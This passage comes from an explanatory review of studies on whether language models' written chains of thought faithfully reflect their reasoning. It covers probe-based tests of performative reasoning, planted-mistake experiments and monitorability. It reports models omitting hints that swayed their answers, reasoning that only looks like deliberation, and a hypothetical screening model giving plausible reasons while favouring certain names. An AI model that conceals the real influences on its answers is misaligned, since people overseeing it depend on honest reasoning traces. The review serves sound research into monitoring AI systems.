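The last result matters most. A hint can influence which facts the model brings up and how it weighs them, and those choices lead to the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such chains are often real reasoning biased by the hint, and that the model leaves out the hint because mentioning it would not help solve the problem.

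Zaman and Srivastava's other main result is less convincing. They sampled many chains for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains from Gemma-3-4B, at least one mentioned the professor hint for close to 90% of questions. But 16 chains would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶) even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, and a person who read a single chain would then usually see no mention of the hint. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers.

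Nostalgebraist argues that other ways of explaining a model's behaviour also have faithfulness problems and provide much less information than a chain does. Even Arcuschin and colleagues, who found the contradictory pairs, think most chains are faithful. They recommend using chains to find reasons to distrust an answer, but not to certify that it is sound.

METR's argument is strong for work that a model can't do without writing, but much weaker for simple influences on its answer, which are often what people want to know about. For example, a model that screens job applications can favour a certain kind of name without any intermediate steps, and its chain may list good reasons about experience.

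The tasks that models can do without a written chain have been doubling in length about once a year. A newer model may therefore be able to skip writing out a calculation that its predecessor had to write out.

### Whether people can still read the chains

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not directly train a model to write clearly. DeepSeek trained its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and its chains mixed languages and were hard to follow. Later open-weight models have mostly avoided this. In Young's tests from early 2026, nearly 88% of the chains in which a model followed a hint contained recognisable words about the hint, which would be unlikely if the models had drifted into a private language.

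A readable chain can still be incomplete. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, its chains could stay clear while showing a smaller share of how it reached its answers.

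## Does the answer depend more on the written steps when the problem is hard?

The answer usually depends more on the written steps when the problem is hard. On easy questions, a model's answer is often fixed before it has written much, and it tends to stay the same even if someone inserts a mistake into the chain. On questions that are hard for the model, the answer emerges more gradually, and an inserted mistake is more likely to carry through to the end. However, the evidence about inserted mistakes comes mostly from small models, and the one reasoning model in the main experiment rarely followed the mistakes.

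### Answers that come before the reasoning

Performative reasoning is text that reads like deliberation even though the model has already settled on its answer internally. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and mostly test recall. The harder ones were the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, which usually need several steps of reasoning.

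The team stopped each chain at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- **Probe:** a small classifier read the model's hidden states up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** the team ended the chain there and made the model pick A, B, C or D at once.
- **Reader:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far and named the answer it was leaning towards, or "N/A" if the text gave no sign.

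If the first two methods succeed long before the reader does, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet show.

The probe had to combine information from the whole chain so far to predict R1's answers well. On MMLU, a simpler probe that read a single token was right only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options, while the full probe averaged 88% across all stopping points. The same kind of probe scored 28% when the team trained it on random labels, so the probe was not solving the questions itself.

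On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. The team summarised this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the chain:

| Difference in slope | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
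| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These numbers compare how fast the two methods improved, not how accurate they were. A high number means that the reader was catching up with a prediction that was already good. A number near zero means that the two methods improved at the same pace, even if one stayed ahead throughout. On GPQA-Diamond the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead, so 0.012 doesn't mean that R1's text showed everything the model had worked out. The contrast between the two sets is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, where the difference only halves.

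MMLU was easier for the probe because the team trained it there and then used it unchanged on GPQA-Diamond. Its average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the harder set, was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. But forced answering needs no training and shows the same contrast. The reader was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which widens the gap, but this instruction applied to both sets.

A more serious problem is that the two sets differ in kind as well as in difficulty. A model may recall a fact at once, however obscure it is. Boppana and colleagues partly got around this by giving the same MMLU questions to smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Averaged over the chain, the probe predicted the answers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the 32-billion one and 88% for R1 itself. The smallest model's answer was nearly unpredictable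 at the start and became clear only in the second half of the chain. Because the questions were the same, this supports the idea that a question's difficulty for the particular model is what matters. The pattern is less certain for the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, because their results were similar and many of the probes for the larger two failed.

#### A first guess can still change

An early prediction doesn't prove that the rest of the chain is for show. A person with a strong first guess may still check it, and the check could change their mind. But one MMLU chain, about the term "New World Order", does look performative. The probe gave R1's final answer a probability of over 90% from the first step. R1 still began by writing that it needed to "recall" the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading didn't change.

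Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer, so stopping when the probe reached 90% would have given the wrong answer.

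The team also measured how much of the text the models could do without. Stopping R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and again kept 97% of the original accuracy. So even on the harder set, the model could, on average, have answered well before the end of its chain.

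#### What backtracking shows

If much of a chain can be performative, phrases like "Wait" might be too. To test this, Boppana and colleagues separated out the chains in which the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. For R1, 215 of 522 MMLU chains met this criterion. They contained 2.0 instances of backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

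Such phrases are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe is too strong, because they were still about half as common in chains where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout.

The written steps are also a poor guide to when the model's internal answer changed. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times, but not on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results changed considerably with the size of the window or the jump.

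### Planting a mistake

Planting a mistake in a chain is a more direct test, because it measures causal dependence, which some researchers call being "load-bearing". Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on a large scale with Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of puzzles and language tasks that language models have found difficult. The procedure had four stages:

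1. The model answers a question, and the team keeps the chain only if it has at least three steps and the answer is right.
2. They alter one step, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.
3. They delete everything after that step.
4. The model has to continue from the altered text.

Making the model continue the altered chain matters because, if it got the chain back in a new message, it could solve the question again from the beginning.

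One of their examples is a shopper who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The altered step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Ignoring the error:** the model carries on with "So she has 8 apples total."
- **Correcting it:** the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7.
- **Following it:** the model concludes that she has 12 apples.

These are the results for 21,238 continuations:

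| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error ignored | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Error corrected | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Error followed | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Of the three outcomes, only the rate of following is reliable, because it is based on whether the final answer was wrong. A language model decided whether Gemma had ignored or corrected an error, and the share of recoveries it classed as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on which of four prompts it was given.

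The position of the error also mattered. The model followed 33.5% of early errors, 27.4% of middle ones and 22.5% of late ones, partly because an early error leaves more steps that can build on it. Ye and colleagues had found that the most influential steps came later in the chain, but they measured the model's confidence right after the damaged step, before an early error could affect later steps.

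### Is it the difficulty or the kind of mistake?

In the original experiment, GSM8K was the only collection where Jia and Mu altered numbers or arithmetic signs. On MMLU and BBH, they inserted false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. Gemma might have ignored the errors on GSM8K because they were easy to ignore, not because the problems were easy. They therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on the BBH task of multistep arithmetic. The table shows how often the model followed each:

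| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers or signs | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The rate is higher on the harder task in both rows, which is good evidence that the task matters. For numerical errors, it is 16 times as high.

The factor of 16 is probably too large. About four in five of the GSM8K alterations only swapped a sign, such as a plus for a minus, and Gemma followed 2.6% of those, compared with 8.6% of the altered numbers. In a further test of small and large numerical changes, Gemma followed between 5.9% and 8.6% on GSM8K and between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. A fairer factor is therefore around 7 to 11, which is still very large.

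Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to all their results, and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This split is less decisive than it sounds, because their measure of difficulty is a ranking of the task collections, so any other difference between the collections also counts as difficulty. The kind of error had a large effect on multistep arithmetic, where switching from false statements to altered numbers raised the rate by 46 percentage points. An altered number damages the calculation itself, while a false statement may be easy to ignore.

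The best comparison is within MMLU, where every question has four options and the team used the same five kinds of false statement throughout. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where it normally gets 93% of the questions right. It followed 35.2% in high-school physics, where it normally gets 67% right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it normally gets 36% right.

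Some of this rise may come from lucky guesses. Suppose the model either gets a question right without guessing or picks one of the four options at random. Its 36% score in college mathematics would then consist of about 15% answered without guessing and 21% guessed correctly. Nearly 60% of its right answers would be lucky, compared with under 3% in high-school psychology. Jia and Mu kept every chain that reached a right answer in at least three steps, including any lucky ones. Almost any disturbance could change a lucky answer, because little supports it.

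Any wrong final answer is labelled "followed", so the label doesn't establish that the model used the altered step. All seven kinds of alteration were meant to do damage, so there is no harmless rewording to show how often the model gets a hard problem wrong after any change at all. Jia and Mu partly check whether the model used the altered step by counting how many of its new words reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, 38% reappeared when the final answer was wrong and 27% when it was right. On BBH the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%, which is weak evidence that the model was using the false statement.

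#### What human labels did to the BBH figure

Two people labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other every time on whether the model had followed the error, and with the original labels in 96% of cases. Most of the disagreements with the original labels were on BBH, where some tasks have words or letters as answers and the scoring program had marked some right answers as wrong.

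In a random sample of 60 continuations, the rate of following on BBH was 24% based on human labels, whereas the original labels had given 44%. The human-labeled rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%. The order of the three is unchanged, but the 24% probably represents only about six continuations, so the difference between MMLU and BBH could easily be chance. The figure for multistep arithmetic is safer because a program can compare whole numbers reliably, though the human sample did not include those continuations.

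### One model that follows more and one that follows less

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, another ordinary model, and with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on R1's chains. The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its accuracy without interference in brackets:

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
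| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma. On every collection, it is less accurate than Gemma and follows more errors, as expected if a model depends more on the written steps when the task is harder for it. The rate at which it follows numerical errors rises from about 12% on GSM8K to about 78% on multistep arithmetic.

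The DeepSeek model is an exception because it followed surprisingly few errors on all three benchmarks. It got only one BBH question in five right, yet followed fewer errors there than Gemma did on MMLU. Jia and Mu call it an exception for a different reason, which is that it followed fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K. But it scored higher on MMLU than on GSM8K in their tests, so its three results are in the order that model-relative difficulty predicts.

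They attribute this to a habit of self-checking from training on reasoning. This is plausible and fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning models could ignore their own wrong totals from earlier turns. A simpler possibility is that the model had already worked out the answer in its thinking section, before it wrote the numbered steps that Jia and Mu altered. Planting a mistake in the thinking itself would be a better test.

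The difficulty figures for this model are also doubtful. It scored 38.5% on GSM8K, far below the roughly 85% in public results, probably because the team turned off random token sampling. GSM8K may therefore be much easier for the model than it appears in the table.

All three models Jia and Mu tested are small, with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the models people mostly use in late 2026.

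### When models recover

Larger models can follow planted mistakes too. The 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham and colleagues tested changed its answer more often on the question sets it found harder. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how large models recover, though only on easy word problems from GSM8K and three simpler collections. They changed a number in correct chains written by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, had the models continue from there, and marked the results by hand.

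They divided the recoveries into acknowledged and silent ones. In an acknowledged recovery, the model names the error, redoes the calculation or states the right value straight away, so the text shows the repair. In a silent recovery, the right value turns up later with no explanation. For example, if the model writes that three spiders have "3 × 8 = 22" legs and then gives the total as 24 in the next line, the answer is right but doesn't follow from the text.

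| GSM8K | Error of 1: recovered | Of which acknowledged | Error of 101: recovered | Of which acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 51 points | 98% | 81 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 3 points | 90% | 2 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 3 points | 79% | 7 points |

All three models recovered more often from large errors. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B almost always did so silently, which suggests that they reached the right value by some route other than the written steps. Jia and Mu found no such effect of error size, but their largest changes only roughly doubled a number, which is much harder to notice than an extra 101 apples in a child's shopping basket.

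Errors were much harder for GPT-4 to undo once the chain had repeated them. On GSM8K, it recovered from 95% of miscopied numbers, where the correct number was still in the text above, and from 79% of wrong calculations. When the chain had already used the wrong result a second time, GPT-4 recovered only 26% of the time.

Difficulty alone does not determine how much a model depends on its written steps. How trustworthy the text looks may matter too. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten letters earlier in the chain with random characters, the rate at which Claude 3 Opus recovered from errors on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, although the typos had nothing to do with the arithmetic.

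These results don't show a steady trend with difficulty. GPT-4 recovered from 74–79% of calculation errors on each of the four collections. Llama 3 70B did worst on GSM8K, which needs the most steps, but all the problems are at school level.

#### Thirteen models on the same problems

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, kept to GSM8K but tested 13 models, including some much newer ones. They gave each model the beginning of a correct solution and asked it to finish, then repeated this with a false equation in the last step they supplied, such as 9 × 4 = 15. These are some of the results:

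| Model | Accuracy, correct start | Accuracy, false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

Most of the large models lost little or no accuracy, while the two smallest lost more than half of theirs. Grade-school problems are harder for a 3-billion-parameter model than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this is again what we would expect if models rely more on the written steps when a problem is hard for them. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better at spotting false equations, whatever the difficulty of the problem. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that they did not test harder problems. On problems it can only just solve, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might follow errors as readily as the small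 models did here.

The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points in this test but followed only 12% of the errors that Jia and Mu planted in its GSM8K chains. In this test the model was completing someone else's solution, while in Jia and Mu's it was continuing its own. The mistakes also differed, since many of Jia and Mu's only swapped a sign.

Other kinds of interference lowered the models' scores much less. A false equation placed after the correct one and attributed to "the problem author" lowered scores by 3 points on average. Adding irrelevant facts to the solution had almost no effect.

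### Why people judge hard chains less faithful

In a study by Shen and colleagues, annotators judged 38.25% of the chains on hard questions unfaithful, compared with 18.18% on easy ones. The questions came from LogiQA, a set of logic questions from civil-service examinations. If answers depend more on the chain when problems are hard, one might expect chains on hard problems to look more faithful, not less.

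The annotators relied on visible signs such as gaps and contradictions, and skipped steps made up about a quarter of the reasons they gave. Harder problems tend to produce more of these faults, as ProcessBench showed for errors in general. But a chain with a gap can still have led the model to its answer.

The labels can also be hard to follow. In one example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for, and the reasoning in the chain is that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and so didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked this unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning" without an explanation, but the chain doesn't seem to overturn anything.

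Shen and colleagues tested planted mistakes on the same chains, so the two measures can be compared directly. They counted a chain as unfaithful if an added mistake left the answer unchanged. On LogiQA, the results matched the annotators' labels only slightly better than random guessing did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the F1 score was 38.3, against 37.0 for a random classifier. For the other three models, the test scored about 10 to 13 points higher than the random classifier. The match was better on algebra problems, where each step tends to rely on the one before. On logic questions, then, a person's judgment that a chain is unfaithful is a poor guide to whether the answer depends on it.

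They also report a higher rate of unfaithful chains on very easy problems, but for a different reason. On these problems, the chain tended to justify an answer the model seemed to have already chosen. Boppana and colleagues found something similar on MMLU.

### Which findings fit together

The studies seem to disagree about whether hard problems bring out more faithful chains, but they ask different questions:

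| Question | On harder problems |
|---|---|
| Has the model settled on its answer before the text shows it? | Less often |
| Does a planted mistake change the answer? | More often |
| Do people reading the chain judge it unfaithful? | More often, on LogiQA |
| Does the chain mention a hint that changed the answer? | Less often, in Anthropic's tests |

All four can be true of a single chain. Suppose a model is given a hard logic question and told that a professor favours option C. It works through the question in writing, skips one inference, resolves its doubts in favour of C and chooses it. The model reached its answer while writing the chain, and a mistake in an early step would probably have changed that answer. An annotator would mark the skipped inference as unfaithful, and the model doesn't mention the professor in the chain.

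So a chain isn't necessarily complete just because the answer depends on it more. Jia and Mu add, as Lanham and colleagues did, that a chain can describe the reasoning accurately even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

For R1, the difference in slope between the probe and the reader nearly vanished on GPQA-Diamond, but for GPT-OSS about half of it remained, and Boppana and colleagues don't explain why. It is also unclear whether strong reasoning models follow their own mistakes on hard problems. The DeepSeek result suggests that they may not, but the errors in that test were in the write-up. The probe results suggest that the models' answers do take shape during a hard chain, so a mistake there would have more chance to affect the answer. An experiment could test this by planting errors in the thinking of a large reasoning model, on problems it solves about half the time, and comparing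 their effect with that of harmless rewordings.

### What a wrong step does to the answer

Greater dependence makes each wrong step more dangerous, and hard problems already produce more wrong steps. The two effects multiply. If a fraction *q* of chains contain an error, and that error carries through to the answer with probability *d*, then

share of answers spoiled by an error ≈ q × d

A hypothetical model might make an error in 5% of its chains on easy problems and follow 4% of those errors to a wrong answer, so that about 0.2% of its answers are wrong because of an error in the chain. If it makes an error in 50% of its chains on hard problems and follows 25% of those errors, 12.5% of its answers are wrong for this reason. These wrong answers are about 60 times as common on the hard problems, although errors in the chain are only 10 times as common.

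*d* is harder to estimate for a model's own errors, because they differ from planted ones. When Yee and colleagues examined 74 chains in which GPT-4 had made its own errors, only 7 involved a wrong calculation that the model carried forward. A planted error also interrupts a chain that was heading for the right answer, whereas a model that makes its own error may have misunderstood the problem and have no correct reasoning to return to. *d* could be much higher for such errors than the planted-error tests suggest. It is probably lower for the false starts in a reasoning model's long chain, since most of the erroneous statements that Lee and colleagues traced had no connection to the final answer.

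Jia and Mu doubt that models can be monitored by reading their chains. They argue that the chain carries no signal on easy tasks, because the model ignores it, and that on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. The second claim is too pessimistic for most uses. If a model is only answering a question, a monitor can read the finished chain before anyone relies on the answer, and the steps on a hard problem are worth reading because they influence the result. However, checkers are also least reliable on hard problems. The monitor does have to be quick when an agent acts as it goes, for example by sending an email halfway through a task.

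The planted-error tests apply most directly to agents, which constantly take in text they didn't write, such as search results, program output or reports from other agents. A false statement in this text enters the context much as a planted error does. The agent will probably still get the right answer on an easy task, but it is more likely to build on the false statement when the task is near the limit of its ability. After using the statement once or twice, it may be much less likely to recover.
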